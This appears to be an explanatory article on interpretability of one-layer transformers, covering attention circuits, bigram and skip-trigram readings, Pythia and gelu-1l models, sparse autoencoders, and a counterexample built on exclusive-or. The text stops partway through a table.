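# One-layer transformers as a testbed for interpretability: what they can represent and what deeper models add

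## What one-layer and deeper transformers are made of

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) and computes, at every position, a probability for each token that might come next. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until those probabilities fit a large body of text. The result is a collection of matrices with no labels. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how the network computes its predictions by studying its weights and its activations, the intermediate values it produces as it processes text.

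Large transformers have dozens of layers; GPT-3 has 96. Researchers who want to understand such networks often begin with a model that has only one. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) argued for starting with the simplest possible models and working upwards, hoping that patterns found there would recur in large ones. Their paper, from the AI company Anthropic, also supplied much of the notation the field now uses.

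### One token on its way through one layer

Suppose the model's input is the unfinished sentence "Today Barack Smith called, and later Barack", with each word and the comma as one token. At the last position, the model has to predict what follows the second "Barack".

The token enters as a vector $t_i$ with one entry for every token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 in the models of Elhage and colleagues), a 1 in its own place and zeros everywhere else. The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns it into a much shorter vector:

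$$x_i = W_E\, t_i$$

The vector $x_i$ has length $d_{\text{model}}$, the width of the model. It is the initial value of the residual stream, the running sum that the model keeps for each token position. Every later component reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding a vector. The stream itself does no processing. So far, the two occurrences of "Barack" have the same vector.

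Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. Each head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the current position and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ at every position up to and including it. The dot products of query and keys, passed through a softmax, give weights that sum to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'})}$$

(Implementations usually divide the dot product by the square root of the head's width first, a constant that $W_Q$ can absorb.) The head then takes the weighted average of the value vectors $W_V x_j$ and maps the result back to the width of the stream:

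$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

The four matrices work in two pairs. $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ determines how strongly one position attends to another, and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ determines what the head passes on from the attended position. In a one-layer model, one can extend both pairs to act directly on tokens. The QK circuit, $W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E$, gives an attention score for every pair of tokens, such as the score for "Barack" attending back to "Smith". The OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, gives the effect that an attended "Smith" has on the score of every possible next token, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, the last step of the model. The 2021 models add position information just before computing the queries and keys, so position affects where a head attends but never enters the residual stream.

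The heads of a layer run side by side, and the model adds all their outputs to the stream:

$$x'_i = x_i + \sum_h h(x)_i$$

Next comes the MLP layer, which treats each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix with one row per neuron, applies a non-linear function to each result, and projects back down:

$$m_i = W_{\text{out}}\; \text{GELU}(W_{\text{in}}\, x'_i + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

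The MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Without the non-linear function, its two matrices would be equivalent to a single linear map. The non-linearity allows a neuron's response to two inputs together to differ from the sum of its responses to each.

GELU is one choice for that function. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined it as

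$$\text{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. They arrived at it by imagining a neuron that randomly keeps its input with probability $\Phi(x)$ and otherwise replaces it with zero; the average output of that neuron is $x\,\Phi(x)$. An input of 3 comes out as almost exactly 3, an input of 1 as 0.84, an input of −1 as −0.16 and an input of −3 as almost 0. The older ReLU function, $\max(x, 0)$, passes positive inputs unchanged and cuts negative ones off at a sharp corner. GELU rounds that corner off and dips slightly below zero on the negative side, and far from zero the two functions agree.

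Finally the unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U\,(x'_i + m_i)$$

The formulas leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream's vector each time a component reads from it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of this operation into the neighbouring matrices, but the rescaling depends on the input, so it remains as a variable factor. Statements about matrix products in these models are therefore accurate only up to that factor.

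A one-layer transformer has one attention layer followed by one MLP layer. In an attention-only model, which has no MLPs, a layer is one set of attention heads. The embedding and unembedding do not count as layers, so a zero-layer model still makes predictions. Its logits are $W_U W_E t_i$, which depend only on the current token because no information moves between positions. A one-layer model with an MLP performs two operations in sequence, attention and then neurons, so the layer count can mislead. However, its attention heads cannot use one another's outputs, because they all read the same $x$.

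### Statistics of the training text and of the current text

Much of the debate about one-layer models concerns how far short token patterns account for their predictions. A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens. Bigram statistics record how often each token $C$ follows each token $B$ in the training text:

$$P(C \mid B) = \frac{N(BC)}{N(B)}$$

where $N$ counts occurrences. After "Barack" the training text often has "Obama", an example that Elhage and colleagues use. A trigram is three adjacent tokens, and trigram statistics predict the third from the two before it, here from "later Barack":

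$$P(C \mid AB) = \frac{N(ABC)}{N(AB)}$$

Tables of this kind grow quickly. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion bigrams and 125 trillion trigrams. A training text of 300 billion tokens can contain at most about 0.24% of those trigrams.

A skip-trigram has the form "A … B C", where the gap after A can be any length. The earlier token A and the current token B together raise or lower the probability that C comes next. In the example sentence, "Smith … Barack Smith" is a skip-trigram in which the earlier "Smith" makes "Smith" more likely to follow "Barack".

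An in-context bigram pairs the current token with the token that followed it earlier in the same text. In the example, "Barack" has occurred once before, followed by "Smith", so the in-context bigram predicts "Smith", while the bigram from the training text predicts "Obama". After training, the model's weights hold a fixed entry for the training bigram, which applies to every text in which "Barack" appears. The weights can't hold the in-context bigram, because the pair may never have occurred in training, so the model has to compute it from the text at hand. Replacing "Smith" with "Nguyen" changes the in-context prediction to "Nguyen", but the training bigram still predicts "Obama".

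The skip-trigram and the in-context bigram both favour "Smith" here, so a single correct prediction does not show which one the model used. Their predictions differ for the text "Today Anna Smith called Barack, and later Barack". The in-context bigram predicts a comma, since a comma followed the first "Barack". The skip-trigram "Smith … Barack Smith" still favours "Smith", because it does not depend on which tokens were adjacent earlier in the text. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues found them only in models with at least two attention layers.

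### The models

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only models with zero, one and two layers. They left out MLPs because they had made little progress in understanding them, and called the omission a major weakness because MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They refer to an earlier paper by Kaplan and colleagues for their training data.

Two years later, another Anthropic team restored the MLP layer. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer, which they called, in some sense, "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". Its neurons use ReLU rather than GELU.

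The model gelu-1l is of the same general kind. Nanda released its weights under an open licence as *GELU_1L512W_C4_Code*, a label that gives the activation function, the single layer, the width of 512 and the training data. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* repeats the 2023 analysis on this model, which differs from Anthropic's in width, number of neurons, activation function and training text. A finding that appears in both studies therefore holds despite all these differences, but when the results disagree, the comparison alone can't show which difference was responsible.

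Pythia is a family of deeper models from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes on the same data in the same order. They published 154 saved copies of each model from throughout training, including ten from the first 512 steps. They also trained a second model of each size on a version of the data with near-duplicates removed.

| Model | Layers | Width | Neurons per layer | Activation | Training data |
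|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, attention-only (2021) | 0, 1 or 2 | 768 (typical) | none | none | as in Kaplan and colleagues |
| Anthropic, one-layer (2023) | 1 | 128 | 512 | ReLU | the Pile, 100 billion tokens |
| gelu-1l | 1 | 512 | 2,048 | GELU | 80% web text (C4), 20% Python code; 22 billion tokens |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 | 2,048 | GELU | the Pile, about 300 billion tokens |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | GELU | same |
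| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | GELU | same |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8,192 | GELU | same |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 8,192 | GELU | same |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 10,240 | GELU | same |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 16,384 | GELU | same |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 5,120 | 20,480 | GELU | same |

The Pile is a public collection of mostly English text. The neuron counts for Pythia assume that each MLP layer is four times as wide as the model, as is usual, and this reproduces the published parameter counts exactly. For the smallest model, Pythia-70M, the count is 6 × (12 × 512² + 13 × 512) + 2 × 512 = 18,915,328, excluding the embedding and unembedding, which make up the remaining 51 million or so parameters. Pythia-1B has fewer layers than Pythia-410M but is twice as wide, so larger models in the family are not always deeper.

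### What Pythia changes besides depth

gelu-1l and Pythia-70M look like a natural pair for studying depth. They have the same width, the same number of neurons per layer and the same activation function, and one has six layers where the other has one. But their layers differ in construction. A standard layer, such as the one in gelu-1l, runs attention first and lets the MLP read the result:

$$x' = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

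In Pythia the two run in parallel, and both read the stream as it stood at the start of the layer:

$$x'' = x + \text{Attn}(x) + \text{MLP}(x)$$

An MLP in Pythia therefore receives the attention output of earlier layers but not of its own. The first layer's MLP receives only the embedding, which contains no position information because Pythia's rotary embeddings act on queries and keys, so its neurons depend only on the current token. A neuron that responds to "Barack" only when a head has brought over information from an earlier "Smith" can exist in the single layer of gelu-1l, but in Pythia it can exist only from the second layer onward. A one-layer model built like Pythia would be even weaker than gelu-1l, because its MLP could only refine the prediction that the current token already gives.

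Biderman and colleagues chose the parallel layout because it trains more efficiently and had become common in the largest models, and they wanted one design for all sizes. They noted that practitioners generally advise against it below 6 billion parameters, but their small models performed about as well as comparable models from Meta's OPT family. Similar benchmark scores do not show that the two layouts divide work among a model's components in the same way, so a difference between gelu-1l and Pythia-70M may come from depth, layout or training text. Pythia was trained on almost fourteen times as much text, in a different mix. Comparisons between Pythia sizes are cleaner because the data and layout stay fixed.

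### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Explaining an MLP layer neuron by neuron quickly fails in the 2023 model, where Bricken and colleagues show a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each stand for one understandable property of the text and can involve many neurons. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, gives examples such as "this text is Python code" and "this text is a Bible verse", and adds that people normally reserve the word "feature" for properties that the model actually represents.

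Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which could explain why neurons respond to such mixtures. For example, three feature directions can fit in a two-dimensional plane at angles of 120°. A unit vector along one direction has a projection of −0.5 on each of the others, and a ReLU sets these negative values to zero. If only one feature is active, the output therefore shows which one it is and how strong it is. If two are active at full strength, each appears at half strength. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at any one time.

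However, mixed neurons do not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model must split its probability equally among three tokens in the remaining cases, and the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the mixed neuron even though the features never overlap.

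A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover the features from the activations. Let $x$ now stand for a vector of $n$ neuron activations. The encoder computes $m$ feature activations, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ has length 1 and is the direction of one feature; together the columns form the dictionary. Training minimises

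$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature activations and so pushes most of them to zero, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Without this pressure the problem would have no definite answer, since infinitely many combinations of 4,096 directions produce the same 512 numbers. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and analysed one with 4,096 in detail; the autoencoders for gelu-1l have 16,384 features.

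The encoder and decoder have separate weights because feature directions overlap. The decoder column represents a feature's contribution to the activations, while the encoder row has to detect that feature without also responding to features that overlap with it, so the best directions for the two may differ. In gelu-1l, $W_{\text{out}}$ maps 2,048 neurons to 512 stream dimensions, so three quarters of the dimensions of activation space have no effect on the model's output. An autoencoder trained on the neurons still uses part of its capacity on these dimensions, and *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* suggests training on the MLP's output instead.

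## The view that one attention layer is a table of bigrams and skip-trigrams

According to Elhage and colleagues, a one-layer attention-only transformer amounts to one bigram model plus several skip-trigram models, all of which a researcher can read directly from the weights. They argue for this mostly with algebra, rewriting the model in an equivalent form that ties every weight to particular tokens. The rest of their evidence comes from searching the rewritten weights for large entries.

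### The zero-layer model as a bigram table

The argument starts from a model with no attention at all, whose logits are $W_U W_E\, t_i$. Multiplying a matrix by a vector with a single 1 picks out one column, so this model does nothing but look up a column of $W_U W_E$. The column for "Barack" holds a score for every token that could follow "Barack". Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, and for a current token $B$ with column $\ell_B$ that loss is

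$$-\sum_C P(C \mid B)\, \log \text{softmax}(\ell_B)_C$$

where $P(C \mid B)$ comes from the bigram statistics. The sum is smallest when the softmax of the column equals the bigram distribution, and that happens when

$$\ell_{B,C} = \log P(C \mid B) + k_B$$

The constant $k_B$ is the same for every next token, so it cancels in the softmax. The best possible zero-layer model therefore stores the logarithms of the bigram statistics.

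A one-layer transformer can store the bigram table only approximately. The full table for 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries, while at a width of 768 the embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ together hold about 77 million numbers. Their product has a rank of at most 768, so every column is a mixture of the same 768 columns, and tokens with similar successors end up with similar mixtures. Elhage and colleagues note that many older word embeddings also amount to a factorisation of a log-likelihood matrix. They also advise against taking the name "unembedding" literally, because if $W_U$ undid $W_E$, their product would be the identity matrix and the model would predict that every token repeats itself.

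### From a product of layers to a sum of paths

Now add one layer of attention heads. Without an MLP, the steps of the one-layer model combine into a single formula:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U \Big( W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j \Big)$$

Multiplying out the bracket gives

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, \big(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\big)\, t_j$$

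Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. The original formula is a product in which every factor is a layer. The expanded formula is a sum in which every term follows one route from the input tokens to the logits. A model with 12 heads has 13 such terms: a direct path that skips the heads, and one path through each head. No path runs through two heads. (With a second layer such paths appear, and the analysis becomes much harder.)

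Layer normalisation complicates this only slightly. The normalisation before the heads acts on the bare embeddings, so Elhage and colleagues apply it to the embedding matrix in advance. The normalisation before the unembedding depends on the text, but it multiplies all 13 terms at a position by the same number, so their relative sizes don't change.

The direct path has the same form as the zero-layer model and can only affect bigram predictions. However, its entries no longer match the bigram statistics, because training fits the sum of all the paths. If the heads already account for part of what follows a token, the direct path only has to supply the rest. Elhage and colleagues find that it often covers bigrams that no broader grammatical rule would predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

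The softmax exponentiates each logit, so adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against an unaffected token by $e$, about 2.7. Each path therefore multiplies the odds by its own factor, and the final odds are the product of these factors.

Take the sentence "Today Barack Smith called, and later Barack" again, with invented numbers. Suppose that at the last position the direct path gives "Obama" a logit of 6 and "Smith" a logit of 2. One head places 0.8 of its attention on the earlier "Smith", and its OV circuit has an entry of 6 for the effect of attending to "Smith" on the logit of "Smith". The head then adds 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, which raises that logit to 6.8. If the other contributions are negligible, "Smith" is about 2.2 times as likely as "Obama". These logits are computed entirely from attention weights and entries in tables indexed by tokens.

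### Attention patterns and the freezing trick

The term for a single head has two factors that depend on different weights: the attention weight $A^h_{ij}$, which comes from the QK circuit, and the OV circuit. When the current token $B$ attends to an earlier token $A$, the head changes the logit of a next token $C$ by

$$(\text{attention from } B \text{ to } A) \times (\text{OV entry for } A \text{ and } C)$$

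These three tokens form the skip-trigram "A … B C". The current token, $B$, affects what a head adds only through the attention weight on $A$, so two different current tokens that attend equally strongly to the same "Smith" receive the same change in their predictions.

Is it legitimate to study the two circuits separately, given that the model always uses them together? Elhage and colleagues answer with a thought experiment in which one runs the model twice on the same text. On the first run one records every head's attention pattern, which depends only on the QK circuits. On the second run one discards the patterns that the model computes and substitutes the recorded ones. The weights $A^h_{ij}$ are now constants, and the logits become

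$$\text{logits}_i = \sum_{j \le i} M_{ij}\, t_j$$

with fixed matrices $M_{ij}$. That is a linear function of the tokens. Each token makes its own contribution, and the contributions add up without interacting.

In the example, freezing the pattern and replacing the earlier "Smith" with "Nguyen" swaps one column of the OV circuit for another, still multiplied by 0.8. If the model runs normally, the replacement also changes the attention scores, and the weight on "Nguyen" might be 0.5. Freezing therefore makes the OV half of a head fully transparent but leaves out the nonlinear step, which is computing the pattern. Every text has its own frozen pattern and therefore its own linear function. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the pattern depends on all the tokens up to the current one, because the softmax divides each score by a sum over all of them. They treat this as a technicality,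 but their critics disagree, and the best-known counterexample to the table reading relies on tokens competing for attention in this way.

### What the largest entries show

Elhage and colleagues searched the multiplied-out circuits for large entries and found that most heads use much of their capacity for copying, where an attended token raises its own logit most and the logits of similar tokens somewhat less. The QK circuit restricts where this happens, because a token mainly attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow it. *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies*, a set of informal notes, describes one of the paper's examples. The tokens "are", "looks", "is" and "provides" all attend strongly to an earlier "perfect", which raises the logit of "perfect" and, more weakly, those of "super", "absolute" and "pure". The word "perfect" is more likely to appear in a text that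 already contains it, and more likely to appear after "looks" than after "the".

This is a crude form of in-context learning, a language model's ability to adapt its predictions to the preceding text. The head uses a general association, stored in its weights, between "looks" and words such as "perfect", regardless of how the text first used "perfect".

A more intricate case involves spaces. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, usually attach a space to the start of the word after it, so a fairly uncommon name like " Ralph" is one token in the middle of a sentence. At the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark, the name has no space before it, and the tokenizer splits it into "R" and "alph". Elhage and colleagues found heads that partly specialise in such words. When the current token is "R", the head attends back to " Ralph" and makes "alph" more likely as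 the next token.

They describe this as a special case in which a one-layer model can "kind of mimic" an induction head. A real induction head needs two steps, because the model must first record which token came before which. The token " Ralph" already contains both halves in the right order, so one step of attention is enough. This works only if the model learned the link between the whole word and its pieces during training. It fails for an invented name, even one that the tokenizer always splits the same way, because no single token contains the whole name.

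Some large entries do not concern copying. An earlier "Israel" with the current token "K" makes "nes" more likely, which makes sense only to a reader who knows that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Other entries depend on technical details of the text. A token made of several spaces shows how far a line of code is indented, and in the typesetting language LaTeX, a command must follow a backslash. For puzzling cases, Elhage and colleagues suggest typing the tokens into a search engine and looking at its autocomplete suggestions.

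The examples in the paper are curated, although uncurated lists of the largest entries are also available for several models. Either way, large entries show what strong effects a head can have for some tokens, but not what share of the model's predictions comes from such effects. That share depends on how often each combination occurs and on the many small entries that nobody inspects.

### Heads that attend by position

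A few heads in the one-layer models mostly ignore which tokens are present and attend to fixed relative positions. The paper shows one that attends to either the current token or the previous one. Such a head must compute relative positions from absolute ones, because the model adds a separate vector for each position $p$ before computing queries and keys.

Rotation makes this possible. Suppose two dimensions of the position vector are $(\cos \omega p, \sin \omega p)$ for some frequency $\omega$. The dot product of the vectors for positions $i$ and $j$ is then $\cos(\omega(i-j))$, which is largest when $j = i$. If $W_{QK}$ first rotates the vector for $i$ backwards by the angle $\omega$, the dot product becomes

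$$\cos\big(\omega(i - 1 - j)\big)$$

and the maximum moves to $j = i - 1$, the previous token. One frequency gives a broad peak that repeats further back, but several frequencies added together give a sharp one. The same rotation works at every point in the text.

These heads fit the table reading less neatly than the copying heads do. If a head always attends to the previous token $A$, its contribution to the score for the next token $C$ doesn't depend on the current token $B$. The model adds this "$A$ ? $C$" score to the bigram score for "$B$ $C$". The sum resembles a trigram prediction but can't fully reproduce one, because a trigram table has a separate entry for every combination of $A$, $B$ and $C$.

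### Counting copying heads with eigenvalues

An OV circuit has too many entries for inspection to settle what a head mainly does, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a statistic that would detect copying automatically. They chose eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector that $M$ rescales without changing its direction:

$$M v = \lambda v$$

The OV circuit maps attended tokens to changes in the logits, so its input and output are both vectors with one number per vocabulary token. If an eigenvector has a positive eigenvalue $\lambda$, attending to its mixture of tokens raises the logits of that same mixture. The mixture could be broad, such as all plural words, or narrow, such as the different capitalisations of one word. Eigenvectors usually have both positive and negative entries, so a more accurate picture is two opposed groups, such as singular and plural words, where attending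 to one group raises the logits of its own members and lowers those of the other.

Comparable random matrices have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many are complex. The OV circuits of untrained models have similar eigenvalues. After training, many heads have mostly positive eigenvalues, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model copy to a significant degree. Elhage and colleagues got the same impression from reading through the expanded weights.

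Each head is 64 dimensions wide, so its OV circuit has at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues. For any two matrices of suitable shape, $AB$ and $BA$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so we can compute them by multiplying the factors in the other order, which gives a 64 × 64 matrix instead of one with 50,000 rows and columns.

Positive eigenvalues are still not proof of copying. The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal, and a diagonal entry of the OV circuit is the effect of a token on its own logit. Positive eigenvalues therefore guarantee that tokens raise themselves on average, but some tokens may do the opposite. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show it:

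$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -3 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive. Yet attending to the second token adds the second column to the logits, which lowers that token's own logit by 1. This can happen because the eigenvectors, $(1, 1)$ and $(3, 2)$, point in nearly the same direction instead of at right angles.

Elhage and colleagues discuss this weakness and compare other measures, such as whether the diagonal entries are mostly positive, which they are, and how often a token raises itself more than it raises any other. All of these measures suggested copying, though they trusted none of them as a complete definition. Part of the difficulty is that "copying" has no sharp boundary. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than the tokens themselves, which helps the model choose the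 right pronoun or verb form. The figure of 10 out of 12 is good evidence that copying dominates in this model, but the exact count depends on how copying is defined.

### Errors built into the factored form

The table reading also predicts mistakes. A head represents its effect on a skip-trigram with earlier token $a$, current token $b$ and next token $c$ as a product of two functions:

$$f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b)\, f_2(a, c)$$

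The first comes from the QK circuit and the second from the OV circuit. No part of the head depends on $b$ and $c$ together. A full table of skip-trigrams for 50,000 tokens would have 125 trillion entries, while the two circuits have 5 billion between them. But because the head is split into these two circuits, it has to treat some combinations alike.

Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with two English phrases. After "keep", the token "in" often leads to "mind" ("keep this in mind"), and "at" often leads to "bay" ("keep them at bay"). Suppose one head handles both. It has to attend to "keep" from "in" and from "at", and an attended "keep" has to raise both "mind" and "bay". With invented attention weights of 0.5 and 0.4, and OV entries of 4 and 3, the head adds the following to the logits:

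| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| "at" | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The head raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" along with the real phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". An increase of 1.5 multiplies the odds of "bay" after "in" by about 4.5. Choosing other numbers wouldn't remove the false phrases. The head could bring the entry for "in bay" down to zero only by not attending to "keep" from "in", which also removes "in mind", or by not raising "bay", which also removes "at bay".

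The direct path reduces the error by giving "bay" a low score, since "bay" rarely follows "in". It can't cancel the error, because any correction it made would also apply to texts without "keep". Elhage and colleagues call such cases bugs and report seeing them often in the expanded weights, but they add that sharing entries in this way probably benefits the model overall. The bugs interested them because the weights explain errors that would baffle someone who saw only the model's outputs. They did not measure how much the bugs increase the loss or check whether larger models still have them.

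Later experiments at Anthropic showed that the restriction applies to individual heads, not to the whole layer. For *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. These skip-trigrams conflicted like the two "keep" phrases, sharing an earlier token but having different continuations. When there were more conflicting patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads, so looking at a single head was misleading.

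How two heads can solve the problem became clear in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), where Conerly, Jermyn and Olah describe an algorithm that handles many conflicting skip-trigrams with no error at all. Applied to the "keep" phrases, it works like this:

1. The first head always attends to the current token. It raises "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", as though "keep" were always present.
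2. The second head attends to "keep" if the text contains it, and then adds nothing. If "keep" is absent, the second head attends to the current token and subtracts what the first head added.

With "keep" in the text, only the correct continuation gains. Without it, the two heads cancel and neither phrase gets a boost.

This solution removes the bug, but it makes skip-trigrams harder to read off the weights. In both heads the OV entries for "keep" are zero, so a search for large entries would find a bigram "in mind" in the first head, its negative in the second, and strong attention to "keep" with no direct effect on any prediction. The skip-trigram "keep … in mind" appears nowhere in the tables, even though the model implements it perfectly. It arises because attention to "keep" takes attention away from the current token.

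The evidence for this algorithm is narrow, since both updates report preliminary results from models trained on artificial sequences instead of language. The division between heads was also less clean in trained models, with each head handling a subset of the skip-trigrams. The frequent bugs in the 2021 language models suggest that training often leaves the errors in place when a model has twelve heads and a very large number of useful patterns to learn.

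### How much the tables explain

Elhage and colleagues were careful not to overstate what they had achieved. A single expanded OV matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, which would take 79 years to read at one per second without stopping. Expanding the whole model gives 25 matrices of this size, two for each of the twelve heads and one for the direct path. Together they hold over 60 billion entries, although the model itself has only about 79 million weights. Elhage and colleagues describe the result as "a compressed Chinese room", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who understands no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules written in English. Expanding the weights leaves the researcher with the rules on what they call "a giant pile of cards".

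Individual entries can also be misleading. If two heads attend to the same token, training can divide an effect between them in many ways, so one head's entry may be near zero only because the other head produces the effect. Regression coefficients are hard to interpret for the same reason when the variables are correlated.

Attention scores are also hard to compare across current tokens. The softmax is applied separately for each current token, and adding the same constant to all of that token's scores doesn't change its attention. A score of 5 between "in" and "keep" can therefore mean strong or weak attention, depending on the scores between "in" and the other tokens in the text. Ranking skip-trigrams by strength requires a common scale for the scores of different current tokens, and Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to choose one.

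"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes understanding the model in the way one understands a giant linear regression or a large database. One knows what every entry means and how the model combines the entries, and in the paper's view, "There's no longer any algorithmic mystery." But the paper had no summary short enough for a person to keep in mind. The paper expresses the hope that a suitable decomposition of the matrices would provide one. The low rank of the circuits gives some reason for that hope, because a matrix of rank 64 has far less structure than its billions of entries suggest.

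Later work on a deeper model casts doubt on using single heads as the units of the table. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer in an 18-layer transformer. The substitute had 100,000 features, each of which could draw on any combination of heads. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They also found signs that where information moves is linked to what information moves, so that it is better to study the two together. These results may not hold for a model with one layer and twelve heads, but they agree with the toy experiments in suggesting that a single head is often the wrong unit. Jermyn and colleagues see explaining why models attend where they do as the core remaining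 problem, which the freezing trick leaves open by design.

Path expansion still gets some way into a model that has an MLP. The input to each neuron is a linear function of the residual stream, so the same expansion gives, for the whole layer,

$$a_i = W_{\text{in}} W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, \big(W_{\text{in}} W^h_{OV} W_E\big)\, t_j$$

if one ignores the biases. The first matrix lists how strongly each current token excites or inhibits each neuron, and the others do the same for attended tokens. On the far side of the neurons, $W_U W_{\text{out}}$ gives the effect of each neuron on every logit. Between the two stands the activation function, and there the expansion stops.

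*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) avoids the obstacle by changing the architecture to use bilinear MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two linear functions of its input. The layer's effect is a sum over pairs of inputs, so the weights contain a number for every combination of an attended token, a current token and a next token. Unlike in a lone attention head, this number doesn't have to split into two factors. In a single-layer model of this type, the paper examines skip-trigrams that end in a quotation mark. For one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights pair a verb of speaking, such as "say", "shout" or "whisper", with a comma or a colon. GELU neurons do not reduce to products of pairs, so the weights of a model like gelu-1l don't provide such a table.

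## The objection that a one-layer GELU model does more than such tables

Two facts count against describing a one-layer GELU model as a collection of bigram and skip-trigram tables. The attention weights of a head sum to 1, so each earlier token affects how much the others contribute. The model also has an MLP, whose neurons can respond to combinations of tokens in ways that a sum over single tokens can't reproduce. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, relied only on the first fact in his objection, which concerns models with no MLP.

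### Four strings that defeat a skip-trigram table

Shlegeris read Elhage and colleagues as claiming that one can rewrite a one-layer attention-only model exactly as a set of bigrams and skip-trigrams. To refute that claim, he invented a language with four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model reads the first three letters and has to predict the fourth. The answer is T if the first letter is A or the second is D, but not both, and F otherwise, which makes it the exclusive-or of the two conditions.

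No single letter helps with the prediction. Of the two strings that contain A, one ends in T and the other in F, and the same goes for B, C and D. The current token is always Q, so bigrams don't help either.

Adding up skip-trigrams doesn't get round this. In a set of skip-trigrams, each earlier letter adds a fixed amount to the logits, given that the current token is Q. That is a logistic regression with one weight per letter. Let $s(A)$ be the amount by which A raises the logit of T relative to F, and let $k$ be the bigram contribution of Q. To get all four strings right, the regression needs

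$$s(A)+s(C)+k>0, \qquad s(B)+s(D)+k>0$$

$$s(A)+s(D)+k<0, \qquad s(B)+s(C)+k<0$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $s(A)+s(B)+s(C)+s(D)+2k>0$. Adding the last two gives $s(A)+s(B)+s(C)+s(D)+2k<0$, so no choice of weights satisfies all four. If the four strings are equally common, such a model does best by assigning 50% to each answer every time, which gives a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

Two attention heads solve the task perfectly. The table gives their pre-softmax attention scores from Q and the effect of attending to each letter.

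| Attended letter | Head 1: score | Head 1: effect | Head 2: score | Head 2: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | very low | none | very high | none |
| B | very high | none | very low | none |
| C | 0 | raises T | 0 | raises F |
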